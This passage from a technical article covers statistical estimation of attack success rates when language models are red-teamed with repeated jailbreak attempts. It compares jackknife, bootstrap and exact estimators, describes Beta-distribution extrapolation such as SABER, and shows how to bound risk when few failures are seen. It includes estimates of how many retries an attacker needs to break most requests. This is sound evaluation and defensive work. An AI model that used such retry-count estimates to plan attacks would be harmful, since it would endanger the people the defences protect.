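where ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the errors of the two half-sample means, each rescaled to have a variance of 1. They are independent standard normal variables at any sample size, so the distribution of â does not depend on n at all. It averages 1, as it should. But in about a quarter of samples it is less than a tenth of the true value, and in about one sample in six it is more than double. This is as true of 20 million observations as of 20.

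A single split inflates the variance because it gives only one piece of information about how much the data vary, the difference between the two half-sample means. A sample variance pools n − 1 independent pieces. A larger sample makes the difference between the means smaller, but it shrinks the bias at the same rate.

The corrected estimate still converges on θ, because the jackknife subtracts â/n, and dividing by n eventually makes the error from even an erratic â negligible. But the split increases the higher-order variance. An asymptotically linear estimate of a contributes its error to the A₃ term of the expansion, while the split-sample estimate contributes to A₂, where its own variance adds to the higher-order variance. In the normal example, the variance of the corrected estimate, multiplied by n, is approximately 4θ + 2/n with the leave-one-out jackknife and exactly 4θ + 4/n with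 the split-sample version. With θ = 1 and n = 20, these are 4.1 and 4.2, a difference few analysts would notice. If θ = 0, there is no first-order variance, and the split roughly doubles the total.

Hahn and colleagues prove that the split-sample jackknife has twice the higher-order variance of the leave-one-out jackknife for any maximum likelihood estimator that meets their conditions, and they find the same factor for panel data. In a simple time-series model where each value depends on the previous one, the split-sample jackknife has twice the higher-order variance of an analytical correction.

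### The red-team case with two attempts

For ASR@2 the whole comparison takes a few lines of algebra, and the results are exact. Let q̂₁ and q̂₂ be the safe rates in the two halves of the sample, so that q̂ is their average. The split-sample estimate of q² is

2q̂² − ½(q̂₁² + q̂₂²) = ½(q̂₁ + q̂₂)² − ½(q̂₁² + q̂₂²) = q̂₁q̂₂.

The correction reduces to multiplying the two halves' safe rates. Because the halves are independent, the product averages exactly q². To find its variance, let e₁ and e₂ be the errors in the two rates, each with variance pq/(n/2), or 2pq/n. Then

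q̂₁q̂₂ = q² + q(e₁ + e₂) + e₁e₂.

The middle term has variance q² × 4pq/n = 4pq³/n. The last has variance (2pq/n)² = 4p²q²/n². The two terms are uncorrelated, so

variance with one split = 4pq³/n + 4p²q²/n².

The leave-one-out jackknife gives the share of all pairs of attempts in which both attempts were harmless. Score each attempt 1 if it was harmless and 0 if it was a failure, and subtract q from each score to get its error. Expanding the products of scores gives q² + 2qe plus the average, over all pairs, of the product of the two errors. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Each product has variance p²q² and is uncorrelated with the others, so

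leave-one-out variance = 4pq³/n + 2p²q²/(n(n − 1)).

A single split has extra variance because it averages over fewer pairs of attempts. The leave-one-out jackknife uses every pair, while the product q̂₁q̂₂ uses only pairs with one member in each half. With 20 attempts, that is 100 of the 190 pairs, so the higher-order term of the variance is p²q²/100 with one split and p²q²/190 with the jackknife. In a large sample, such pairs make up close to half of the total, so using a single split roughly doubles this term.

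At p = 0.1 and n = 20, the leading term of the variance is 0.01458 for both methods. The higher-order term adds 0.00008 with one split and 0.00004 with the leave-one-out jackknife, so the totals differ by only 0.3%. Correcting the bias at all has a larger effect. The uncorrected estimate has a variance of 0.01398, about 4% lower than with either method, because its bias term offsets part of its leading error when failures are rare and their distribution is skewed.

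The split-sample bias estimate is poor, which is much easier to see when it is examined on its own. Its absolute size is (q̂₁ − q̂₂)²/4, which for the team's data is zero if the failures fall in different halves and 0.01 if they fall in the same half. The true bias at p = 0.1 is 0.0045. Over repeated tests with 20 attempts each, the standard deviation of the bias estimate is 60% of the true bias for the leave-one-out method and 150% for the split-sample method. With 2,000 attempts, it falls to 6% for leave-one-out but only to 141% for split-sample.

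### Why the penalty grows with k

A poor estimate of the bias does little harm when the bias is small, as it is for ASR@2. For ASR@k the quantity to estimate is q^k, which curves more sharply relative to its slope as k rises. The same expansion gives a leading variance of k²pq^(2k−1)/n. The higher-order term under the leave-one-out jackknife, as a fraction of the leading one, is approximately

(k − 1)²p / (2qn),

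and one split doubles it. At p = 0.1 and n = 20 the fraction is 0.3% for k = 2 and 22% for k = 10. It grows with the square of k − 1, while the number of attempts only divides it once. If k is near 1/p, the fraction is roughly 1 divided by twice the expected number of failures, so what matters for the penalty is how many failures the team expects to see.

The formula predicts that at k = 10 the variance of one split is about 18% higher than that of the leave-one-out jackknife. The exact figure, from adding up all possible tests, is 9%. The formula overstates the increase because an expansion in powers of 1/n is not very accurate with two expected failures. The next table gives the exact results for p = 0.1 and n = 20, where the true ASR@10 is 0.651.

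| Estimate of ASR@10 | Average | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 0.568 | 0.0751 | 0.0820 |
| Bootstrap | 0.632 | 0.0860 | 0.0864 |
| Leave-one-out jackknife | 0.647 | 0.0872 | 0.0872 |
| Split-sample jackknife, one random split | 0.642 | 0.0948 | 0.0949 |
| Split-sample jackknife, average over all splits | 0.642 | 0.0879 | 0.0880 |
| Exact subset estimator | 0.651 | 0.0858 | 0.0858 |

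The bootstrap and the leave-one-out jackknife have nearly the same variance, as the theory predicts. Using a single split loses about as much precision as discarding one or two of the 20 attempts. This loss brings no benefit when the attempts are i.i.d., but it is small compared with the error from leaving the bias in. For an average over fifty requests, all with p = 0.1, the mean squared error would be 0.0020 with one split per request, 0.0018 with the leave-one-out jackknife and 0.0084 with no correction.

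### Averaging over many splits

A team that prefers the split-sample method can remove most of the extra variance by repeating the split and averaging the results. For ASR@2, averaging over all possible equal splits gives exactly the leave-one-out estimate. Each split uses the pairs with one attempt in each half, and every pair is separated this way in the same number of splits, so the result is the plain average over all pairs. The team's estimate is 0.19 when the failures are in different halves, with probability 10/19, and 0.20 when they are in the same half, with probability 9/19. The weighted average is 0.1947, the same as the leave-one-out estimate.

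For ASR@10 the same weights give (10/19) × 0.651 + (9/19) × 0.856 = 0.748, while the leave-one-out answer is 0.756. The two no longer match because the estimate now involves groups of more than two attempts, which a half-sample of 10 attempts handles differently from a sample of 19. Averaging over all splits still lowers the variance from 0.0948 to 0.0879, which removes about nine tenths of the excess over the leave-one-out jackknife. There are 92,378 ways to halve 20 attempts, but a team doesn't need to try them all, because the variance added by the choice of split is inversely proportional to the number of random splits averaged. Twenty splits bring the total variance down to 0.0882.

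Averaging over splits also prevents an analyst from seeing the data and then choosing the split that gives the answer they want. With 2 failures in 20 attempts, someone who tried five random splits and kept the lowest estimate would report 0.651 about 98% of the time. *Adjusting for Many Covariates in Randomized Clinical Trials with GLMs* (2026) raises similar concerns about a different use of splitting, in which one part of the data fits an adjustment for patients' characteristics and the other part estimates the effect of treatment. It warns that many trials are too small to split without a substantial loss of precision, and that the instability from splitting makes results harder to replicate. It instead proposes a jackknife that uses the whole sample.

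The general jackknife formula works with any number G of equal groups, and using more than two also lowers the variance. In their supplement, Hahn and colleagues show that the higher-order variance is G/(G − 1) times that of the leave-one-out jackknife. The factor is 2 for halves, 1.5 for thirds and 1.11 for tenths.

But smaller groups leave more bias, because the assumption that bias is inversely proportional to sample size fails in very small samples. In the ASR@10 example, using two groups of ten attempts removes 89% of the bias, four groups of five removes 78%, and twenty groups of one removes 30%. The leave-one-out jackknife avoids this trade-off because its smaller samples overlap and each contains 19 of the 20 attempts.

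These choices can matter a great deal even when the data are simple failure counts. *Bias Correction with Jackknife, Bootstrap, and Taylor Series* (2017) studies estimates of a function of p from binomial data and proves that jackknives which leave out different numbers of observations can behave drastically differently. It also reports that if an analyst repeatedly applies the bootstrap correction to its own output, both the bias and the variance may diverge.

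### Two simulations

Hahn and colleagues tested the theory on two econometric problems where no exact formula is available. Their paper appeared in *Quantitative Economics*, which checked that the data and code reproduce the results.

In one simulation, people choose whether to take a treatment. Each person takes it if a score based on background variables exceeds their hidden resistance to it. The aim is to estimate the treatment's average effect among people in the middle of the resistance scale. The estimator first predicts who takes the treatment, then uses those predictions in a second regression. Only four of the 19 background variables affect the choice. Including the other 15 adds noise to the predictions, and this noise biases the second regression.

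With 1,000 people and 20 regressors, including the constant, the uncorrected estimate had a bias of 1.95 over 2,000 simulated datasets. (The errors appear to be multiplied by √n, since the standard deviations barely change with sample size.) The bootstrap reduced the bias to 0.43, and both jackknives reduced it to about 0.71. But every correction made the estimate less accurate overall, raising the root mean squared error from 4.66 to 5.22 with the leave-one-out jackknife, 5.45 with the bootstrap and 5.61 with the split-sample jackknife. The leave-one-out jackknife removed more than half of the bias, but it also raised the variance by about half, and variance already made up most of the mean squared error.

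The same simulation supports the theory's ranking of the corrections. With ten regressors and 1,000 people, the standard deviations were 5.32 for the leave-one-out jackknife, 5.38 for the bootstrap and 5.68 for the split-sample version. With 3,000 people, they were 4.88, 4.88 and 5.01. The gap between the split-sample version and the other two narrows as the sample grows, as expected for a higher-order difference.

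The split does much worse in the other simulation, which imitates a study of whether women work and follows 500 women over four or eight periods. The model is a probit, a standard regression for yes-or-no outcomes, with a separate unknown constant for each woman. The table shows the results over 1,000 simulations for the coefficient on the number of children aged 0 to 2, with four periods. All figures except those in the last column are percentages of the true coefficient. The last column shows how often a test rejected the true value, which it should do 5% of the time.

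| Method | Bias | Standard deviation | Root mean squared error | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | −41.9 | 24.7 | 48.6 | 54% |
| Analytical correction | −8.2 | 19.0 | 20.7 | 6% |
| Leave-one-out jackknife | 21.2 | 16.7 | 27.0 | 14% |
| Split-sample jackknife | 37.7 | 49.5 | 62.2 | 53% |

Here the analytical correction and the leave-one-out jackknife lowered both the bias and the standard deviation, while the split-sample jackknife was worse than no correction. Its standard deviation was three times that of the leave-one-out jackknife, so its variance was nearly nine times as large, far more than a doubled higher-order term would suggest. This is probably because each half contained only two periods. In a model of this kind, a woman who works in both periods, or in neither, provides no information about the effect of children, so much of the data in each half was useless.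 A red team that splits 20 attempts faces a similar risk when one half contains no failures.

With eight periods, the standard deviation was 9.3 for the leave-one-out jackknife and 16.3 for the split. The split did at least have a lower root mean squared error than the uncorrected estimate, 17.8 against 20.3. Hahn and colleagues also cite three earlier simulation studies in which the split-sample jackknife gave more scattered estimates and less reliable confidence intervals than the alternatives. *Two-Way Fixed-Effects Panel Quantile Regression* (2026) found a split-sample correction more dispersed than the uncorrected estimator, even though the two have the same first-order variance. Its explanation, which it describes as heuristic, is that some observations lie on one side of the fitted line in the full sample and on the other in a half-sample.

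### The conditions, and the one that rare failures strain

The comparison between corrections assumes that the observations are i.i.d. When attempts depend on one another, the leave-one-out jackknife can fail, and splitting into blocks may be better despite its higher variance.

The theory also requires smoothness. For maximum likelihood estimators, Hahn and colleagues assume that the log of the probability model has seven continuous derivatives. ASR@k is smooth enough because it is a polynomial in p, but some other summaries cause problems. *Bias Correction and Inference for Panel Quantile Regression* (2026) describes a case in which the usual ranking of the two jackknives reverses. The position of a quantile, such as a median, among the sorted observations depends on the exact sample size, so dropping one observation shifts it slightly. The leave-one-out jackknife multiplies the resulting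 difference by nearly the sample size and fails to remove the leading bias. The split-sample jackknife removes it because its weights are small. A red team could run into this problem if it reported the median or 90th-percentile failure rate across its requests.

The efficiency condition is easy to satisfy for i.i.d. attempts on one request, because the observed rate c/n is the maximum likelihood estimate of p and ASR@k computed from it is also efficient. The condition could fail if a team discarded some attempts or weighted them arbitrarily. Two asymptotically linear estimates of the bias might then lead to different higher-order variances. The split-sample estimate would still not stabilize, because that failure doesn't depend on efficiency.

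The remaining condition, that the true parameter lies strictly inside its possible range, is hardest to rely on when failures are rare. Any p above zero formally satisfies it, but the theory describes what happens as n grows while p stays fixed, so the expected number of failures, np, also grows. A team testing a well-defended model often has a larger n only because p is smaller. If np stays at 2, the number of failures varies from test to test about as much with 2,000 attempts as with 20.

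The leave-one-out jackknife then loses its distinguishing property, that its bias estimate becomes more precise relative to the true bias as attempts increase. For ASR@2, the standard deviation of this estimate is 60% of the true bias at p = 0.1 and n = 20, and 71% at p = 0.001 and n = 2,000, despite a hundred times as many attempts. The split-sample estimate is worse, at 158% in the second case, but neither method estimates the bias reliably.

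When failures are rarer still, the choice between methods hardly matters. At p = 0.01 and n = 20, about 82% of tests contain no failures, and all the corrections return zero for them. Random splitting can change the estimate only if there are at least two failures to divide between the halves, which happens in fewer than 2% of tests.

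## Many requests with few attempts each

Most red-team tests cover many requests. The team sends each of R requests to the model n times and reports the average ASR@k over the set. If request i has failure rate pᵢ, the team is estimating the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k, and the plug-in estimate replaces each pᵢ with that request's observed rate, cᵢ/n. Averaging over more requests reduces the noise in this estimate but not its bias.

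### A bias that more requests cannot remove

The general problem goes back to Neyman and Scott (1948), in *Consistent Estimates Based on Partially Consistent Observations*. In one of their examples, an instrument measures many different quantities, n times each. They call the instrument's error variance a structural parameter because it affects every measurement, and each quantity's true value an incidental parameter because it affects only n measurements. Maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameter values that make the data most probable, estimates the error variance from the spread of each quantity's measurements around their average. That spread tends to be too small because the average is calculated from the same n measurements and so lies in the middle of them. As the number of quantities grows, the estimated variance converges to (n − 1)/n times the true value, which is half the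 true value when each quantity is measured twice.

Neyman and Scott conceded that this particular bias is easy to correct, but argued that maximum likelihood can converge on a wrong value when each new series adds a new unknown parameter. Econometricians call this the incidental-parameters problem. It arises in panel data, where a model may include a separate constant for every person or firm.

Average ASR@k has the same structure as the panel data problems studied in econometrics. Each request has its own failure rate, which is estimated from only n attempts. *Fixed Effect Estimation of Large T Panel Data Models* (Fernández-Val and Weidner, 2017) gives a simple rule that the bias is of the order of the number of estimated parameters divided by the number of observations. A red-team test with R requests has R unknown rates and Rn attempts, so R cancels and the bias is of order 1/n. *Nonlinear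 Panel Data* (Newey, 2007) explains that the noise in each unit's estimate averages out in a linear model but not in a nonlinear one. This is why the average failure rate is unbiased even with one attempt per request, while average ASR@k is not.

Suppose every request has p = 0.1 and the team makes 10 attempts on each. The true average ASR@2 is 0.190. The plug-in estimate for each request is too low by p(1 − p)/n = 0.009 on average, so the plug-in average approaches 0.181 as the team adds requests. With 100 requests, the standard error (the standard deviation of the average over repeated tests) is 0.016, and the bias is about half of that. With 10,000 requests, the standard error falls to 0.0016 but the bias is still 0.009, more than five standard errors.

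Fernández-Val and Weidner calculate that a bias of one standard error reduces the coverage of a nominal 95% confidence interval to less than 83%. In the ASR@2 example, the bias equals one standard error at about 330 requests. For ASR@10 with 20 attempts per request, this happens at only 11 requests because the bias is much larger.

With R requests and n attempts per request, more attempts reduce both the bias, which is of order 1/n, and the standard error, which is of order 1/√(Rn). The ratio of bias to standard error is therefore of order √(R/n). Hahn and Newey (2004), in *Jackknife and Analytical Bias Reduction for Nonlinear Panel Models*, study panels in which the number of periods grows in proportion to the number of units, which keeps this ratio constant. They show that confidence intervals based on the uncorrected estimate are then wrong however large the panel becomes, and that intervals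 based on a jackknifed estimate are right. Average ASR@k is an average over the incidental parameters, whereas Neyman and Scott's error variance is a parameter that all the series share, but Hahn and Newey give corrections for such averages too.

The mix of failure rates also matters. For a given k, the approximate bias for a single request is largest at p = 1/k, where it is about 0.18k/n. For ASR@10, requests that fail about 10% of the time therefore contribute the most bias, and requests that almost always or almost never fail contribute little. Keeping the approximate bias of a plug-in average under one percentage point for any mix would take about 18 × k attempts on each request, or 180 for ASR@10.

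The team doesn't need that many attempts if it uses the exact subset estimator, which requires only n ≥ k. The average of its per-request estimates is unbiased for any number of requests and any mix of rates. Fernández-Val and Weidner similarly recommend that panel studies use an estimator that works with a fixed number of periods if one exists.

### Leave out attempts, not requests

The jackknife and the bootstrap can also reduce this bias, but only if the analyst resamples attempts rather than requests. Test results are usually stored in a table with one row per request, and standard software leaves out or redraws rows. For average ASR@k, resampling rows always gives a bias estimate of zero.

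The jackknife and bootstrap over requests both estimate zero bias because the reported figure is a plain average over requests. If the plug-in estimates for the R requests are g₁ to g_R and their total is G, leaving out request i gives an average of (G − gᵢ)/(R − 1). The mean of these R leave-one-out averages is (RG − G)/(R(R − 1)), which equals G/R, the original figure. The bootstrap average over redrawn requests is also G/R. Both methods measure only the bias introduced by averaging over requests, which is zero. The bias arises earlier, when the analyst converts each request's observed rate into an estimate of ASR@k.

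Suppose a team makes 10 attempts on each of three requests and sees 0, 1 and 4 failures. The plug-in estimates of ASR@2 are 0, 0.19 and 0.64, which average 0.277. Leaving out one request at a time gives averages of 0.415, 0.320 and 0.095, and their mean is again 0.277. Leaving out one attempt at a time within each request gives corrected estimates of 0, 0.200 and 0.667. These average 0.289, the same as the exact subset estimator.

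The panel jackknife in Newey's notes leaves out one whole time period at a time. In a red-team test, this means dropping the first attempt on every request and recomputing the final figure, then restoring those attempts and dropping the second on every request, and so on. The leave-one-out formula then applies, with n as the number of attempts per request. For a plain average over requests, this is the same as correcting each request separately. The panel version is more convenient when the final figure is a curved function of the average, such as its logarithm, because it corrects the whole calculation in one pass.

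Treating all Rn attempts as a single sample can also cause errors. With 100 requests and 10 attempts on each, dropping one attempt shortens one request's record from 10 to 9 and leaves the other 99 unchanged. The jackknife should therefore multiply the average change in the estimate by (n − 1)R, or 900. The usual recipe for a single sample of 1,000 attempts multiplies it by 999, which makes the correction 11% too large. In a bootstrap, redrawing attempts from the whole pool is a worse error because it mixes easy requests with hard ones. The bootstrap should draw n attempts from each request's own record.

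Resampling whole requests still shows how much the average might change with another set of requests. When an attacker learns from earlier attempts, the analyst has to resample complete campaigns rather than single attempts.

The jackknife's assumption about the bias also holds only when there are enough attempts per request. Newey reports a simulation of 100 units with a yes-or-no outcome and a true coefficient of 1. With eight periods, the uncorrected estimate averaged 1.18 and the jackknife estimate 0.95. With four periods, the averages were 1.42 and 0.75, so the jackknife turned a large overestimate into a substantial underestimate.

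### When k is larger than n

A team may have 10 or 100 attempts per request and want to know what an attacker could do with 1,000. The exact subset estimator is then undefined, and no other unbiased estimator exists.

The average of any estimate based on n attempts is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, whereas ASR@k has degree k. When k is greater than n, the two can agree for at most k values of p, so no estimator can be right on average over a range of failure rates.

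Testing more requests does not solve this problem. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) point out in *Few Trials, Many Metrics* that if the requests are a random sample from some population, the counts depend on that population only through the averages of p, p², …, pⁿ. Average ASR@k depends on the averages up to p^k, so when k is larger than n, two populations can give the same distribution of counts but different values of average ASR@k.

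Two populations can give the same results at n = 2 and still have very different average ASR@50. In population A, half of the requests never fail and half have a failure rate of 0.2. In population B, 80% of the requests have a failure rate of 0.05 and 20% have a rate of 0.3. With two attempts per request, both populations produce no failures on 82% of requests, one failure on 16% and two on 2%, so even a million requests would not be enough to distinguish them. But average ASR@50 is 0.50 in population A and 0.94 in population B.

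The resampling corrections also fail here because they rely on an expansion in which the bias is roughly proportional to 1/n, which is inaccurate when k is much larger than n. For p = 0.01, n = 20 and k = 200, the true ASR@200 is 0.866 and the plug-in estimate averages 0.182. The approximate formula predicts a bias of −1.35, which is impossible for an estimate of a probability.

The corrections leave the estimate at zero for the 82% of requests that show no failure. A request with one failure has a plug-in estimate very close to 1, which the leave-one-out jackknife raises to 1.95. These impossible values are too rare to offset the zeros, so the corrected estimate averages only 0.339.

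### Fitting a distribution of failure rates

An analyst who wants to go beyond k = n has to assume something about how failure rates vary between requests. The usual choice is a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1. It has two shape parameters, α and β, and its mean is α/(α + β). When α is below 1, the density rises steeply towards zero, which means that many requests have very small failure rates. Feng and colleagues base their forecasting method, SABER, on this assumption. The calculation has four steps:

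1. Count the failures cᵢ on each request.
2. For any trial values of α and β, work out how probable each count is. A request drawn at random from the Beta distribution has c failures in n attempts with probability C(n, c)·B(c + α, n − c + β)/B(α, β), where B is the beta function, which statistical software can compute. This is the beta-binomial distribution.
3. Add up the logarithms of these probabilities over all requests, and find the α and β that make the total as large as possible.
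4. Compute average ASR@k from the fitted values as 1 − B(α, β + k)/B(α, β).

When n is small, Feng and colleagues advise against the simpler approach of fitting the Beta distribution directly to the observed rates cᵢ/n, because it treats noisy rates as exact. The beta-binomial probabilities in step 2 allow for the variation in the observed rates that is due to chance.

The fitted distribution helps most with requests that have not failed yet. Suppose α = 0.4 and β = 4, values that Feng and colleagues use in their simulations. A request with no failures in n = 10 attempts has a plug-in rate of zero. The model gives it an expected failure rate of α/(α + β + n), or 0.028, and about a 20% chance of failing at least once in the next 10 attempts.

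With these parameters, the average failure rate is 0.091, and average ASR@k is 0.407 at k = 10, 0.736 at k = 100 and 0.894 at k = 1,000. If every request had a failure rate of 0.091, ASR@10 would be 0.614 and ASR@100 would be practically 1. Average ASR@k rises more slowly under the Beta distribution because requests with high failure rates fail early, leaving those with low rates.

For large k, the share of requests that have not yet failed is roughly proportional to k^(−α). This leads to the version of SABER that worked best in most of Feng and colleagues' tests. It starts from the observed ASR@n, which is simply the share of requests with at least one failure in n attempts, and uses the model only for the rest of the way:

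ASR@k ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n)·(n/k)^α.

In the example, increasing the attempts from 100 to 1,000 multiplies the share of unbroken requests by 10^(−0.4), or 0.40. That share falls from 26.4% to 10.5%, so the estimated ASR@1,000 is 0.895.

### How well extrapolation has worked

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 HarmBench requests, with every combination of three attacks, two models and two judges. They made 10,000 attempts on each request to establish the true ASR@1,000, then used SABER to predict it from samples of 100 attempts per request. The predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the plug-in estimate.

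The plug-in estimate does badly here. With n = 100 and k = 1,000, a request with one observed failure gets an estimate above 0.9999, and a request with none gets zero. The plug-in average is therefore almost exactly the share of requests that failed at least once in 100 attempts, which is in effect an estimate of ASR@100, whatever larger k the analyst uses.

SABER's largest error was for the attack that randomly changes the text, used against GPT-4.1-mini with a language model as the judge. SABER predicted 82.5%, while the true value was 88.6% and the plug-in estimate was 67.0%. The method also worked with much less data in at least one case. From 10 attempts per request with the Jailbreak-R1 attack, it predicted an ASR@50 of 93.05%, while the true value was 93.3% and the plug-in estimate was 70.6%.

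The number of requests matters as well as the number of attempts, because each request is one observation of the distribution. When Feng and colleagues reduced the set from 159 requests to 40, the average error rose from 1.7 to 2.9 points. With about 800 attempts in total, the average error was 3.0 points for 80 requests with 10 attempts each, and about 3.4 points for both 40 requests with 20 attempts each and 159 requests with 5. With ten times as many attempts, the three designs had nearly equal errors, so a team has some freedom in how it divides attempts among requests.

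The same fit can estimate how many retries an attacker needs to break a given share of requests. From 200 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues estimated the number needed to break 95% of requests. In the three cases they report, the estimates were 466, 382 and 197, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. These are short extrapolations, since the true numbers are all less than two and a half times the 200 attempts used.

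Tironi and colleagues tested a more flexible model, a mixture of up to four Beta distributions. They chose the number of distributions with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a better fit but penalises extra parameters. Their data came from AI models solving mathematics and science problems, so they estimated the chance of at least one correct answer in k attempts, which has the same formula as ASR@k. They had 80 attempts on each task, drew smaller samples from these, and compared the estimates with the exact subset estimator applied to all 80. The table gives the average errors in percentage points.

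| Tasks | Exact, k ≤ n | Plug-in, k ≤ n | Mixture, k ≤ n | Plug-in, k > n | Mixture, k > n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics contests, 30 tasks each | 0.88 | 1.19 | 1.72 | 4.89 | 2.91 |
| Other mathematics contests, 30 to 53 tasks each | 0.68 | 0.95 | 1.68 | 3.70 | 2.79 |
| Graduate-level questions, 3,600 tasks | 0.10 | 1.42 | 0.20 | 7.18 | 0.70 |

The exact estimator was the most accurate on every set of tasks when k was no larger than n, and the mixture was the most accurate when k was larger. The comparison somewhat favours the exact estimator, because the reference values came from the same formula and included the sampled attempts. But the result agrees with the theory, and Tironi and colleagues also recommend using the exact estimator up to k = n and the mixture beyond it.

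The results for k ≤ n also show that a fitted distribution can be worse than the plug-in estimate. On both sets of mathematics contests, the mixture had larger errors than the plug-in. These sets had only 30 to 53 tasks, which give little information about the shape of the distribution, so the fit adds its own error to a quantity that the data already determine fairly well. With 3,600 tasks, the mixture had much smaller errors than the plug-in.

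### The assumption about rates near zero

Beyond k = n, the estimate depends on requests that have rarely or never failed. A team making 100 attempts would see much the same results whether these requests fail 1 time in 200, 1 time in 20,000 or never, but the difference largely determines what an attacker can achieve in 10,000 attempts. Using a Beta distribution means assuming a particular shape for the distribution of these low failure rates.

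Populations A and B show that a Beta distribution can fit the data perfectly and still give the wrong ASR@50. Like both populations, the Beta distribution with α = 0.8 and β = 7.2 produces no failures on 82% of requests, one on 16% and two on 2%. With two attempts per request and a large enough test, an analyst would therefore arrive at these values of α and β for either population. The estimate of ASR@50 would be 0.81, while the true value would be 0.50 or 0.94, depending on the population.

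Real tests use more than two attempts, which constrains the distribution more tightly, and a tenfold extrapolation is smaller than one from 2 attempts to 50. But a similar ambiguity remains among the hardest requests. Suppose 32 of 159 requests each have a failure rate of 0.0005. With 100 attempts on each, a team would see no failures on any of the 32 about one time in five, and could not then tell these requests from ones that never fail. Compared with such requests, they add about 8 percentage points to average ASR@1,000 and 20 to ASR@10,000.

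A Beta distribution also implies that every request fails eventually, because it gives no weight to a failure rate of exactly zero. Some requests may never fail under a particular attack, for instance because a filter always blocks them. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a fraction of requests is unbreakable, so that ASR@k levels off below 100%. That fraction is difficult to estimate because a finite test cannot distinguish a request that never fails from one that fails extremely rarely.

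The evidence that the Beta shape fits real attacks is reasonable but limited. In Feng and colleagues' goodness-of-fit tests, 9 of the 12 combinations of attack, model and judge passed, one was marginal and two failed. The two that failed had unusually many requests with rates close to 0 or 1, yet their forecasts missed by only 0.5 and 2.3 points. The marginal case had the largest error, 6 points. So the test result was not a good guide to forecast accuracy.

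A fit may also pass because the data are too sparse to reveal its faults. In Tironi and colleagues' study, the criterion chose a single Beta distribution for every fit to the 3,600 graduate-level questions when there were 5 attempts per question. With 35 or more attempts at each of the same questions, it chose two or more components in 75% of the fits.

Nine of SABER's 12 predictions of ASR@1,000 were too low and two were too high, and Feng and colleagues say that underestimates are generally more common. This may be because the tested models had fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution implies, so attacks succeeded on more requests than predicted. Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini are small models, and Feng and colleagues did not test the most expensive frontier models because of the cost. A model with stronger defences might have many requests on which attacks never succeed, and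 SABER would then tend to overestimate the risk.

A team can partly check the assumption on its own data. With 100 attempts per request, it can fit the distribution to 10 attempts per request, predict ASR@100, and compare the prediction with the observed value. If the prediction misses badly, a forecast for 1,000 attempts deserves little trust. An accurate prediction is weaker evidence, because the increase in ASR from 10 to 100 attempts comes mostly from requests with failure rates of a few percent, while the increase from 100 to 1,000 comes from requests that fail less than 1% of the time.

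## Very few failures, and how to report uncertainty

When a model rarely fails, many tests find no failures. The plug-in estimate of ASR@k is then zero, and so is every corrected estimate, because leaving out, splitting or redrawing harmless attempts never produces a failure. Since the recomputed estimates are all zero, each method also estimates a variance of zero, and a careless report would give ASR@10 as 0 with no margin of error.

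*The Price of Thinking* (2026), a study of how much reasoning effort AI models use, notes that the bootstrap "cannot create an event that no observed item contains". The study therefore does not treat a zero-width interval as an upper limit on the true rate. A test with no failures does give an upper limit, but finding it takes a different calculation.

### What a clean test rules out

If the failure rate is p, n i.i.d. attempts are all harmless with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

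p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If the true failure rate were above this bound, the probability of seeing no failures would be less than 1 in 20. For n = 20, the bound is 13.9%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, the bound is approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. This approximation gives 15% for 20 attempts and 3% for 100.

Putting the bound into the formula for ASR@k gives 1 − 0.05^(k/n). Twenty attempts without a failure are therefore compatible with an ASR@10 of 78%. When k equals n, the bound is 95% for any n, so a test without failures is always compatible with a 95% chance of at least one failure if the team repeats it.

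| Clean attempts | Upper bound on p | Upper bound on ASR@10 | Upper bound on ASR@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 77.6% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 45.1% | 99.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 25.9% | 95.0% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 5.8% | 45.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3.0% | 25.9% |

The bound also holds for a fixed set of requests with different failure rates, provided each gets the same number of attempts. A test with no failures is then no more likely than if every request had the average rate, so the formula still bounds the average. Because ASR@k is a concave function of the failure rate, converting this bound to ASR@k also gives a bound on the average ASR@k. For example, if a team makes 10 attempts on each of 20 requests and sees no failures in the 200 attempts, the upper bound is 1.5% for the average failure rate on those requests and 13.9% for their average ASR@10.

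These bounds apply only to the 20 requests tested. A team that wants to generalize to similar requests has less evidence than 200 attempts suggest. In the extreme case, where each request either always fails or never does, nine of the ten attempts on each are redundant, and the upper bound on the average failure rate is 13.9%, the same as for 20 attempts.

### The lopsided bootstrap

Once there are some failures, the bootstrap produces an interval with a positive width, but it is often misleading. The usual version, the percentile interval, runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the redrawn estimates. For 2 failures in 20 attempts, it runs from 0 to 25%. The lower end is impossible, since a model that has failed twice can't have a failure rate of zero. If the true failure rate is 10% and each test has 20 attempts, the percentile interval contains the true rate in about 88% of tests,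 and nearly all of its misses are tests with no failures.

The problem is worse for ASR@k. When a request has 1 failure in 10 attempts, 35% of resamples (0.9^10) omit that failure, and resampling can't add failures to a request that had none. For a plain failure rate, resamples that draw the failure more than once make up for those that omit it. They don't for ASR@k, because each additional failure raises a request's ASR@k by less than the first did.

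Suppose a team makes 10 attempts on each of 100 requests, and 40 requests fail exactly once while the other 60 never fail. The exact subset estimate of average ASR@10 is 40%. Redrawing attempts within each request gives estimates that average 26%, with a 95% interval of about 20% to 32%, which excludes the original 40% estimate. Redrawing whole requests, keeping their attempts intact, gives a 95% interval of about 31% to 50%.

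Redrawing attempts alone also leaves out the variation between requests. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in simulated tests of AI agents that operate apps, in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. Coverage, the share of repeated tests in which a nominal 95% interval contains the true value, was 17% when they resampled only repeated runs of the same task, 56% when they also resampled the app's settings, and 95% when they resampled the tasks too. They recommend resampling at every level, which works for an average success rate. For ASR@k, redrawing attempts within requests would bring the lopsidedness back, so it is safer to redraw only whole requests.

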